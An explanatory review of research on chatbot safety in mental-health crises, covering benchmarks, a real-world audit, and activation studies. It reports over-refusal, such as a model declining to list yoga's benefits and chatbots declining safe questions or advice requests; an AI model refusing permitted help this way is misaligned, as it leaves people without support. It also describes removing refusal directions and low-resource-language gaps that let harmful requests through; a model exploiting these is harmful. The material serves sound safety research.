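The overall scores don't show whether models do worse in implicit conversations than in explicit ones. A model with the median score misses 28.6% of the weighted criteria. It might miss 28.6% in both groups, or 20% in explicit conversations and about 57% in implicit ones (0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 57% ≈ 28.6%). The researchers are releasing the replies and grades for half of the conversations, so others could calculate the rate for each group without running any model again.

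Clinicians in the paper agreed on whether a reply had recognized the distress 79% of the time for implicit conversations and 74% for explicit ones, so hints did not make replies harder to grade. They disagreed mainly about whether a reply had to name the danger or could simply act on it.

Scores were lowest for conversations about non-suicidal self-injury, averaging 62.8%, compared with 75.1% for those about self-worth. The test was not designed to compare slang with plain wording, so it can't show whether the language of self-injury contributed to the lower scores.

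### A filter that responded to the wrong conversations

Claude Fable 5's final reply was blank in 7.5% of attempts, and the same 46 conversations produced a blank on all three runs. For these blank replies, the service responded much faster than usual and marked the messages as filtered. This strongly suggests that a separate filter was stopping the model's replies, though the researchers could not tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model.

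Responses were blank in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating agitation, 15.3% of those about uncontrolled anger and 13.0% of those about psychosis, but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning.

DistressBench scored the silence zero because someone in crisis may experience it as abandonment. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have recorded it as a success.

Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter responded to hostile wording rather than danger. It may also have been screening for threats to other people. Across all 23 kinds of distress, blanks were more common when a user was planning harm (17.8%) than when only thinking about it (2.4%). A filter for violence could produce that pattern, but the paper does not test this explanation.

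Blanks also distorted a comparison between two versions of the model. Claude Fable 5.1, which returned far fewer, scored 71.6% to Fable 5's 69.4%. On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, however, the older version did better, with 74.9% to 72.6%. The newer version's lead came from answering more often, not from writing better replies. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.)

### Twenty thousand real conversations

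In real conversations, people choose their own words, including slang that no researcher thought to test. Stamatis and colleagues used 20,000 sessions with Ash from people who had agreed to let their data be used for research. Their study is the strongest evidence that safeguards can work much better in practice than you would expect from test scores.

Ash's chatbot can offer crisis resources in its reply, and a separate classifier monitors the user's messages and can display a banner with similar resources. In the audit, a language model first read every session four times and flagged possible suicide or self-injury risk. Psychologists then reviewed only the sessions that the language model had flagged and Ash's classifier had not.

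For the September 2025 sessions, a single flag in four readings was enough. For December, the researchers required at least three.

| Number of sessions | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the language model | 576 | 224 |
| Flagged and also detected by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
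| Risk confirmed, no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 sessions with confirmed risk, but the chatbot provided crisis resources in 77 of them. Both failed in the other three, which involved self-injury but not suicide.

Only one of the three looks like a failure to understand coded language. In that conversation, the user's only reference to self-injury was a two-letter abbreviation in the last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, it helped the user through an urge to self-injure without offering crisis resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed.

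Ash also handled a much less familiar code, a user's private system of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. The user first explained the system, then used the symbols alone. The classifier missed them, but the chatbot recognized them and offered help. This is encouraging, but members of an online group rarely explain their code to outsiders.

### How much rarer were the failures?

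Three failures in 20,000 sessions is a rate of 0.015%. Stamatis and colleagues contrast these real-world results with Ash's test failure rates, which ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%. The contrast is less impressive when the rates are calculated with comparable denominators.

Most of the 20,000 sessions were unrelated to suicide or self-injury, whereas every test prompt was about one or the other. Among the 800 sessions that the language model flagged, the failure rate was 0.38%, nearly the same as Ash's 0.4% on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's ten prompts about suicide and self-harm.

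The 11.27% is how often Ash directly answered McBain's questions, not how often it gave harmful replies. Nearly nine in ten of those direct answers were to four questions about getting or giving help. Ash almost never answered the most dangerous questions, but it also answered only about 5% of the safest ones, such as requests for national statistics. It may therefore refuse too often, which the audit could not detect because it tested only for missed risk.

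The tests and the audit also measured different things. The tests used Ash's language model alone and mostly looked for harmful or direct answers, while the audit covered the whole system and checked whether the user had received crisis resources. In Hart's test, Ash gave the American 988 line to someone in London, which the audit would have counted as a success.

### What the flagging could miss

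Nobody reviewed a random sample of the 19,200 unflagged sessions. If someone used a term that neither the language model nor Ash's classifier understood, the session would have looked harmless and no psychologist would have seen it. Both systems could easily miss the same slang. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rate is a lower bound.

The language model's instructions made some misses more likely. It had to look for indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, but not flag ambiguous language alone. It also had to ignore some urges to self-injure if the user was resisting them. These restrictions reduce false alarms but could exclude the short, ambiguous remarks that are most important to find in a safety audit. All three failures came from the September sessions, when one flag was enough, and the stricter rule in December may have hidden others.

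Having psychologists read a random sample of the unflagged sessions would have made the result much stronger. If they read *n* sessions and found no failures, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 3/*n*. With 1,000 sessions, the limit would be 0.3%, which still allows up to about 58 missed failures among the 19,200. Reading more sessions would lower the limit, but the psychologists would also need to know the slang.

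The results may not apply to other chatbots either. People use Ash to discuss their mental health, but a ChatGPT user may mention despair while asking for help with homework. Ash users who agreed to share their sessions may also be more open than those who refused.

Researchers could use real conversations to estimate the missing shares in the prompt-mix formula, but only if they look beyond the messages that existing tools detect. Suppose 40% of at-risk messages are coded, and a detector catches 98% of explicit messages but only 60% of coded ones. Coded messages would make up 29% of those it caught. With the earlier failure rates of 2% for explicit messages and 30% for coded ones, a test built from the detected messages would give an overall failure rate of 10.1% instead of 13.2%. The true gap would probably be larger, because the coded messages that the detector caught are likely to be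 the easiest for a chatbot to understand.

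## Do models fail to recognize the danger, or recognize it and fail to act?

Both failures happen, but in the small open models that researchers have examined most closely, failure to act explains much of the gap between languages. When such a model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, its activations usually still separate that request from harmless ones. Recognition seems weaker in the least-resourced languages and for figurative posts about self-harm. No comparable test of slang appears to exist.

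### How researchers read activations

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, it represents every word fragment as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers and uses 3,072 numbers per fragment in each one. Researchers usually take the activations at the end of a message, because by then the model has processed all of it. They need a copy of the model to do this, so outsiders can study open models this way but not ChatGPT or Claude.

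No single number stands for danger. Researchers therefore run the model on many harmful and many harmless texts, average the activations for each group, and calculate the direction that leads from one average to the other:

*d* = (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻) / ‖*a*⁺ − *a*⁻‖

*a*⁺ is the mean activation on harmful text, and *a*⁻ is the mean activation on harmless text. The bars stand for the length of the difference, and dividing by it gives *d* a length of 1. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (5, 3) and a harmless mean of (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so *d* is (0.8, 0.6).

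To score a new text with activations *a*, researchers project it onto *d* by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

*s* = *a* · *d*

A text with activations (4, 2) scores 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4. The harmful average is 5.8 and the harmless average is 0.8, so this text is closer to the harmful average.

A probe is more flexible. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number, so it can pick up information spread thinly across thousands of them.

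A common measure of success for both methods is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so a model can have a high AUC without refusing any of them.

A high AUC shows that activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Because *d* has a length of 1, adding λ times *d* raises a text's score by λ. Removing the direction sets the score to zero. If either change alters the model's replies, the direction has some influence on them.

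### Harmfulness and refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find the refusal direction in 13 open chat models. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

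Arditi and colleagues built their direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could have represented either harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the two differently. In three small models, activations at the last word of a request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. After the markers that end the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

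Zhao and colleagues then took harmless requests, such as one about how to "kill" the lights in a room, and asked the model whether each could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they pushed its activations along the harmfulness direction, but still answered no when they pushed them along the refusal direction. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it, as an action failure requires.

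Speaking of a single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to a missing ability or an unclear request. However, adding any of these directions to a model produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

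### One direction in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal works the same way outside English. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages to create the PolyRefuse dataset. Removing the English refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in the other languages, and removing directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect. Adding a refusal direction cut compliance with harmful requests to near zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were almost parallel.

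Even if the languages share a refusal direction, models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues attributed this to poor recognition of harmful requests. Harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages, and the harmful requests that models answered lay between the two clusters.

One of the researchers' own results fits this explanation poorly. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 83% in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that Yoruba scored higher than German because its clusters were compact, not because they were far apart. If they are right, the score is a poor guide to how safe a model is in a given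 language.

### A threshold set by English

The separation may instead survive in other languages, but with all the scores lower. In this invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 5, a threshold that suits English.

| Requests | Scores in English | Scores in a second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2.5, 3.5, 4, 4.5 |
| Harmless | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 1.5, 3 |

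In English, the model refuses all four harmful requests and answers all four harmless ones. In the second language, it refuses none, although the scores still separate the two groups well. The harmful request scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

Adding 3.5 to every score in the second language raises the harmful requests to 6, 7, 7.5 and 8. The model then refuses all of them, but it also refuses the harmless request that scored 3 and now scores 6.5. Lowering the threshold by 3.5 would have the same result. In this example, the model can refuse every harmful request without learning anything new about harm, but some over-refusal remains unless the borderline request is treated separately.

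### Twenty-three languages, three models

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found this pattern in real models. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted them by share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten languages, including English, Russian and Japanese, were high-resource (above 1%). Seven, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, were medium-resource. The six low-resource languages (below 0.1% each) were Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

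They tested each model on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. The table gives the percentage that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |

The amount of web text does not explain everything. Llama refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, fewer than in Thai or Hindi.

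GPT-4o mini classified the replies as refusals or non-refusals. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample of 600, and most of its errors were answers counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower. It was also instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some non-refusals may have contained nothing dangerous.

Aziz and colleagues calculated a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together. Removing it in the middle layers cut refusal of harmful requests in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction influenced refusal. They also used it to score requests in the other languages. The AUC for separating harmful from harmless requests was above 0.85 in most of these languages and well above chance in the weakest case, including many cases in which the model seldom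 refused.

As in the invented example, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, but the researchers had to add more of it than in high-resource languages. This is strong evidence that the models had some information about harm in these languages.

It is weaker evidence that the models recognized the harm properly. A low score could mean that the threshold is too strict for the language or that the model represents the danger only weakly, and in practice these may be the same thing. The title draws a sharper contrast between action and representation than the results support.

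### A repair that needs 64 examples

Adding the direction to every request would make a model refuse many harmless ones, so the researchers built a gate. A small classifier uses the model's activations to predict whether a request is harmful. If the classifier predicts harm, the gate adds the direction; otherwise, the gate removes it. The model needs no further training.

They first trained the classifier on high-resource languages alone, then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The table shows the average gap in percentage points (larger is better) between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the six low-resource languages.

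| Model | No gate | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the extra examples, average refusal of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusal of harmless requests rose only from about 10% to 13%. Two earlier methods using the same data produced much smaller gaps between the two refusal rates, and one of them refused more than half of the harmless requests.

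The gate still let about a third of the harmful requests through, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these requests. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of them as harmful, but adding the direction did not produce a refusal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. In Amharic, an extreme case, Qwen's classifier caught 84% of the harmful requests, but for 52% of all harmful requests, the gate added the direction and the model still did not refuse.

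Some of the failures may come from poor command of the languages rather than mismatched generalization. To check that the gate did no damage, Aziz and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions in four of the six languages. Accuracy hardly changed, but it was only 23% to 35% before the gate, and guessing among four options would give 25%. A model might understand enough words to distinguish a request about weapons from one about cooking, but little else.

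### A larger model and less protected languages

Mismatched generalization fits better in a model built for the languages concerned. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major languages of India, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word fragment through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, or experts.

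In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were close to parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions). The change in activations that accompanied a refusal came later and was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. By the last layer, the experts most closely associated with harmful requests in English were almost entirely different from those in the Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that refusal fails at this stage.

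Adding the harmfulness direction throughout the model's reply made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. The model therefore had a useful signal for harm, and its failure is better described as a failure to act than a failure to recognize the danger. However, the signal was weaker in the other languages, where the harmful and harmless averages were 22 to 25 units apart, compared with 37 in English.

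*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a clearer recognition failure in three small models, where harmfulness becomes almost unreadable in some of the lowest-resource languages.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) also found limits to how widely languages share a refusal direction. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, so Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5 14B. In English, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests, and harmful and harmless requests had a separation score of 0.36. The table shows the model's results in the three new languages before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction.

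| Language | Complied, unchanged | Complied, English direction added | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.05 |

The English direction worked almost perfectly in Belarusian and about halfway in the other two. Unlike in the earlier Yoruba result, the languages with the worst separation also had the worst compliance, as we would expect if recognition were part of the problem.

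Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik were much weaker, and Ivanova concludes that they did not reliably affect refusal in any language. That is slightly too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The method may also have disadvantaged both languages, because the model rarely refused in them and there was little refusal behaviour from which to extract a direction. Bashkir's direction also most closely resembled the English one in layers later than the one Ivanova used for the main test.

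Together, these studies suggest that protection declines gradually across languages. In well-protected languages, a shared direction connects harm to refusal. In many others, the model detects the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In the least protected languages, there may be little signal of harm to strengthen.

### Harm or phrasing?

The signal that probes detect may not represent harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of several open models and reproduced the accuracy of above 98% that others had reported. But when they trained a probe on one collection of harmful requests and tested it on another, accuracy sometimes fell to almost zero. A basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar collections.

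They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in harmful requests with harmless content, keeping the sentence structure the same. The probes wrongly classified 63% to 92% of the resulting requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests, most of the errors disappeared. The probes had apparently learned how people who write test sets phrase harmful requests. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words.

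This is a serious problem for the multilingual studies, because PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless requests from some of the same collections. A translated request may keep its original structure, so a high AUC in Khmer could partly reflect phrasing that survived translation. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful requests from two other datasets, one including requests written for Indonesia. The classifiers did well for Gemma and Qwen, but the harmless requests still came from the original source, so differences in phrasing could have helped there too.

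Kompella and Mahajan paired each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, so this objection applies less to their results. Their finding that harmfulness directions are similar across languages is therefore more convincing than a high AUC alone.

Phrasing may affect refusals as well as the probes. In Aziz and colleagues' experiments, removing the direction that separated the two groups also stopped most refusals. If that direction partly tracks phrasing, refusal might depend on phrasing too, and a person who phrases a dangerous request unusually would get less protection in any language.

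### Posts about self-harm

Most of these studies used requests about many kinds of harm. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, of Cardiff University, studied whether self-harm content can be detected from a model's activations. They tested four small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings), on English social media posts, 400 from the X-Sensitive dataset and 600 from SH-Detection. Half the posts from each dataset were about self-harm.

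They trained a separate probe on every layer and tested it on posts not used in its training. The table gives the best AUC for each model.

| Model | X-Sensitive | SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The probes always worked best on the last or second-to-last layer. On SH-Detection, even the smallest model's activations contained most of the information needed to identify self-harm posts. X-Sensitive was much harder. The posts the probes missed there were mostly figurative, about legal cases or the news, or references to popular culture. The false alarms were mainly advocacy posts, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis.

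The missed figurative posts are the closest this research comes to testing indirect wording, and they suggest a failure to recognize the danger. But the researchers don't say how many of the misses were figurative. Some of the others may not have been real failures, since a news story about self-harm is not a disclosure, even if an annotator labelled it as self-harm content. The two datasets also differed in how cleanly they were labelled, so figurative language may explain only part of the gap.

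The choice of method also affected the study's results. Gemma had the highest AUC on X-Sensitive but the smallest separation along a single difference-of-means direction. Its information about self-harm seems to be spread across many directions, so a researcher who checked only one could underestimate how much the model encodes. The direction also changed greatly between early and late layers, so a direction taken from one layer can fail in another.

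Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested what was readable and did not ask the models to reply to the posts, so a model with an AUC of 0.97 might still have replied badly to all of them.

### Telling a model about the danger

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) did collect replies, using posts from the same two datasets and about 1,500 more from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They gave eight models each post in four ways: alone, with a label describing the self-harm or suicidal content, with a response protocol written with clinicians, and with both. GPT-5 nano judged whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

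If the models' main problem had been recognition, the label should have helped. It reduced refusals, but on the Reddit posts it significantly increased the share of replies with problems in four of the eight models and did not significantly reduce it in any. Llama 3.1 8B refused to engage with 13% of the posts without the label and 1% with it, but the share of its replies with at least one problem rose from 56% to 72%. With labelled posts from X, Gemma 3 27B ignored distress less often, but the share of its replies containing inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant or non-credible support services.

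The protocol worked far better, significantly reducing problems in 22 of 24 comparisons on its own and in all 24 when combined with the label. With both, problems appeared in only 2% to 7% of replies. The improvement might be smaller in real conversations, because a protocol that specifies what a reply should contain helps the reply pass a checklist. Still, the result suggests that Li and colleagues' warning may have worked largely through its advice on how to respond.

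This is good evidence that models recognize the danger and fail to act when people disclose suicidal thoughts fairly openly. It is weaker evidence about hints, where a model may need the label because it has not noticed the danger. The label for the Reddit posts was also an unusual warning, a list of psychological themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden.

Goel and colleagues then looked for the source of the refusals. They calculated a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out everything about suicide and self-harm. This direction still predicted which disclosures two models would refuse, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.93. The models may therefore have refused people in distress through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests.

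Removing the direction nearly eliminated explicit refusals, but replies became worse in five of six comparisons. On a set of Reddit posts that included all those Llama had refused, the share of its replies with problems rose from 48% to 72%, and the share that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 74% to 53%.

This limits how much a repair like Aziz and colleagues' could help with self-harm. Strengthening the refusal direction might stop a model from giving out methods in Amharic, but it could also make the model turn away an Amharic speaker who only wanted to talk. The clinicians' protocol reduced both refusals and other problems. When Goel and colleagues restored the refusal signal that the protocol had suppressed in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refusals of Reddit posts rose from 2% to 11%, but problems appeared in only 4% of replies, compared with 45% without the protocol.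 Most of the protocol's benefit must therefore have come from changes other than weaker refusal.

### From translated requests to slang

The multilingual results do not carry over directly to slang. A translated request usually still names the dangerous thing, and a model that knows the language can recognize it. Slang may replace the dangerous word with an everyday one. If a community adopted the term after the model's pretraining data ended, the activations will probably reflect only the everyday meaning, and changing the threshold would not help. A term that has circulated for ten years is more likely to produce a signal that is detectable in the activations but too weak to change the reply.

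Aziz and colleagues found that, on the Indonesian dataset, their classifiers had the most trouble with privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. They note that these requests are worded less directly than many requests about weapons or crime. These subjects are far from self-harm, but the result is consistent with the figurative language missed in the Cardiff study. Failure to recognize danger seems to become a larger part of the problem as wording becomes less direct.

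Most of the models whose activations researchers have examined have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and several date from 2024. Larger models probably understand more slang and more languages, so they would miss danger less often, but they would not necessarily act on what they recognize. DistressBench found a gap in current models between recognizing a crisis and specifying the right help, but it graded only their replies, not their activations. Developers could run the same activation tests on their own closed models, using plain and coded versions of a message. If the coded version scored like harmless text, the model would have missed the danger. If it scored well above harmless text but got a worse reply than the plain version, the problem would be how the model acts on what it recognizes.

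## Does the fault lie in the model, the filters around it or the measurement?

The model, the filters around it or the measurement can be at fault, and most published tests don't show which. In March 2026, Claude and Grok answered some very dangerous questions about suicide through a programming interface but almost never in their own apps, so the apps compensated for weaknesses in the models. Mistranslated prompts and unreliable automated judges can also create an apparent gap between languages or hide a real one.

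If narrow safety training is the cause, a model should understand a message but reply less safely than it would to the same message in plain English. Five other explanations could account for the same bad reply, but each should produce different evidence.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model can't understand the message | It can't restate the message correctly, and it handles harmless messages of the same kind badly too |
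| Helpfulness outweighs the risk | It registers the risk, then does the task anyway |
| The company chose to answer | It makes the same decision nearly every time, in line with the company's rules |
| A separate filter is missing or misdirected | The app and the bare model behave differently, or blocks follow the language or tone of a message instead of its danger |
| The measurement is wrong | The gap shrinks when native speakers check the prompts and grade the replies |

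### Misunderstood messages

Some models fail because they have a poor command of the language. In the joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, two open models produced more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in languages with more training text. Better safety training would not have fixed one model's answer when testers asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The model invented a film career for him, then drifted into English and a biography of Reese Witherspoon.

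Misunderstanding explains far fewer of the failures in stronger models. GPT-5.5 suggested support every time Peart and colleagues' warning signs appeared together, but often did not when the same signs came one at a time. Even small models often detect harm internally in Khmer or Swahili requests that they go on to answer.

If misunderstanding were the main cause, every model should do worst in the languages with the least training text. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* with 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They used 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, each a single model with particular settings for how randomly it picks words. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. But 22 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, failed most often in English.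 Grok gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it had not understood the requests. The researchers therefore used another model to check Grok's replies for signs that it had not understood. This model flagged only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for them barely changed the failure rates.

Some of the 22 configurations share a model, so the pattern is less widespread than the number suggests. Still, neither narrow training nor misunderstanding easily explains it, since safety training centred on English should make English the safest language. Zhang and colleagues do not know what causes it.

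### Noticing the risk and answering anyway

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes a test in which a user reveals distress, for example by mentioning a layoff, and later asks for information that could relate to a suicide method. Sonnet 5 identified the risky context about as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it acted on that context less consistently later in the conversation and more often gave details relevant to a method. This suggests that the model understood the context but failed to act on it.

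Added instructions make a large difference. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5 responded appropriately 63% of the time (±10 percentage points) on its own and 90% of the time (±6) on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every chat. A system prompt does not improve a model's ability to interpret language, so Sonnet 5 must already have been able to interpret these conversations well enough to respond better.

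This is consistent with competing objectives, but also with a narrowly trained model that needs a reminder to apply what it has learned. Researchers could test which explanation is right by keeping the disclosure and removing the task. If the model then responded well, the task had probably been competing with its response to the risk.

### The same questions through an app and an interface

Cantor and colleagues' comparison between apps and programming interfaces shows how much protection a company can add to a model's own. Thirteen clinicians had sorted McBain's 30 questions into five levels of risk, from very low to very high.

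On 9–11 March 2026, the researchers sent every question 100 times by each route to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, for 30,000 replies in total. They used no system prompt on the interface, and turned off memory and personalization in the apps where they could. GPT-4o mini classified a reply as direct if the reply gave specific information or guidance in answer to the question. Its labels matched those of human coders on 96.3% of a sample of 300 replies.

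The table gives the percentage of direct replies.

| Model | Very high risk, interface | Very high risk, app | High risk, interface | High risk, app | Medium risk, interface | Medium risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2 | 5.8 | 61.4 | 40.6 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Claude | 48.2 | 0 | 95.4 | 60.6 | 95.8 | 86.1 |
| Grok | 43.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 | 17.6 | 80.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemini | 15.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 | 85.2 | 81.3 | 89.1 |
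| Llama | 16.7 | 0.2 | 80.0 | 37.8 | 100 | 58.1 |
| All five | 24.8 | 4.6 | 80.1 | 48.4 | 87.3 | 70.9 |

At the two lowest risk levels, nearly every reply was direct by either route.

Three of the six very-high-risk questions asked outright for help with a suicide attempt, and no model answered any of them through the interface in 100 runs. Claude answered the other three, which were less blunt, 289 times out of 300 through the interface but never in its app, so testing only the app would have missed the problem. Claude's own training seems to have covered the most obvious requests and missed closely related ones, as we would expect from narrow learning.

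ChatGPT's protection at the highest risk level came almost entirely from the model, and the app answered slightly more often than the model alone. Gemini's app was also more forthcoming than the model alone on high-risk questions. So the size and direction of the difference between app and model depend on the company.

The app can also keep users from getting help. Two of the medium-risk questions asked for advice for a person with suicidal thoughts. Grok answered both every time through the interface and never in its app. Some replies that Cantor and colleagues counted as indirect still named a support organization, so these users might have received some help, but a direct answer would have been better.

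The two routes differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to filters. Meta and OpenAI do not publish their apps' system prompts. Some indirect replies only reported that a web search had found nothing, which is not a sign of caution. The study also can't show whether the apps' extra protection works equally well for slang or in other languages, because all the questions were single messages in English.

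The results affect how we should read other tests. Peart and colleagues used no system prompt, so their failure rates are for the models alone. Those rates may be too high for the developers' own apps but about right for a small company's app that adds no protection. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, updates to the prompt in its apps do not apply to the programming interface. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai, which protects the app's users but leaves the weakness in the model.

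### Answers that a company intended

Some direct answers are deliberate. All five chatbots gave statistics about suicide almost every time, as most developers would presumably want. A company may also restrict the bare model less so that developers can set rules for their own users. Anthropic's constitution has a section on how Claude should weigh the wishes of developers and users, so some of Claude's answers through the interface may be deliberate too.

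But a chosen rule should produce nearly the same decision each time. ChatGPT's app answered four of the five high-risk questions in 18% to 34% of runs, which is hard to explain as a deliberate policy. Anthropic also did not intend Sonnet 5's lapses after an earlier sign of distress, which it lists as an area for improvement. It encourages developers to add similar instructions to their own apps.

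A company's policy also determines what counts as a failure. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 4.6 on risky single messages because it more often suggested substitutes for self-injury, and Anthropic considers such suggestions potentially harmful. A company that considered them useful would have scored the same responses higher.

### Filters that follow the wrong signal

Filters are trained models too, and their training can be just as narrow. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a new safety filter, reports that a filter trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. The developers first added translations of only the harmful prompts. The filter then learned to treat any non-Latin script as a warning sign, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. They corrected this by including both harmful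 and harmless examples in every language.

Translated test prompts can make a filter look better than it is. *SingGuard* (2026) tested filters on a large set of parallel prompts and on toxic prompts collected in several languages. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.84 on the first set and 0.52 on the second, and WildGuard fell from 0.77 to 0.55. The two sets differ in content as well as origin, and the paper promotes a competing filter, but several filters clearly flagged too few prompts outside English.

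The blank replies in DistressBench seemed to be linked more to hostile wording than to danger. Researchers would have been wrong to attribute them to Claude's training.

### Bad translations and harmless prompts

A mistranslated request can make a model look unsafe for answering a question that nobody meant to ask. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing to separate this problem from others:

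chance of a safe reply = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

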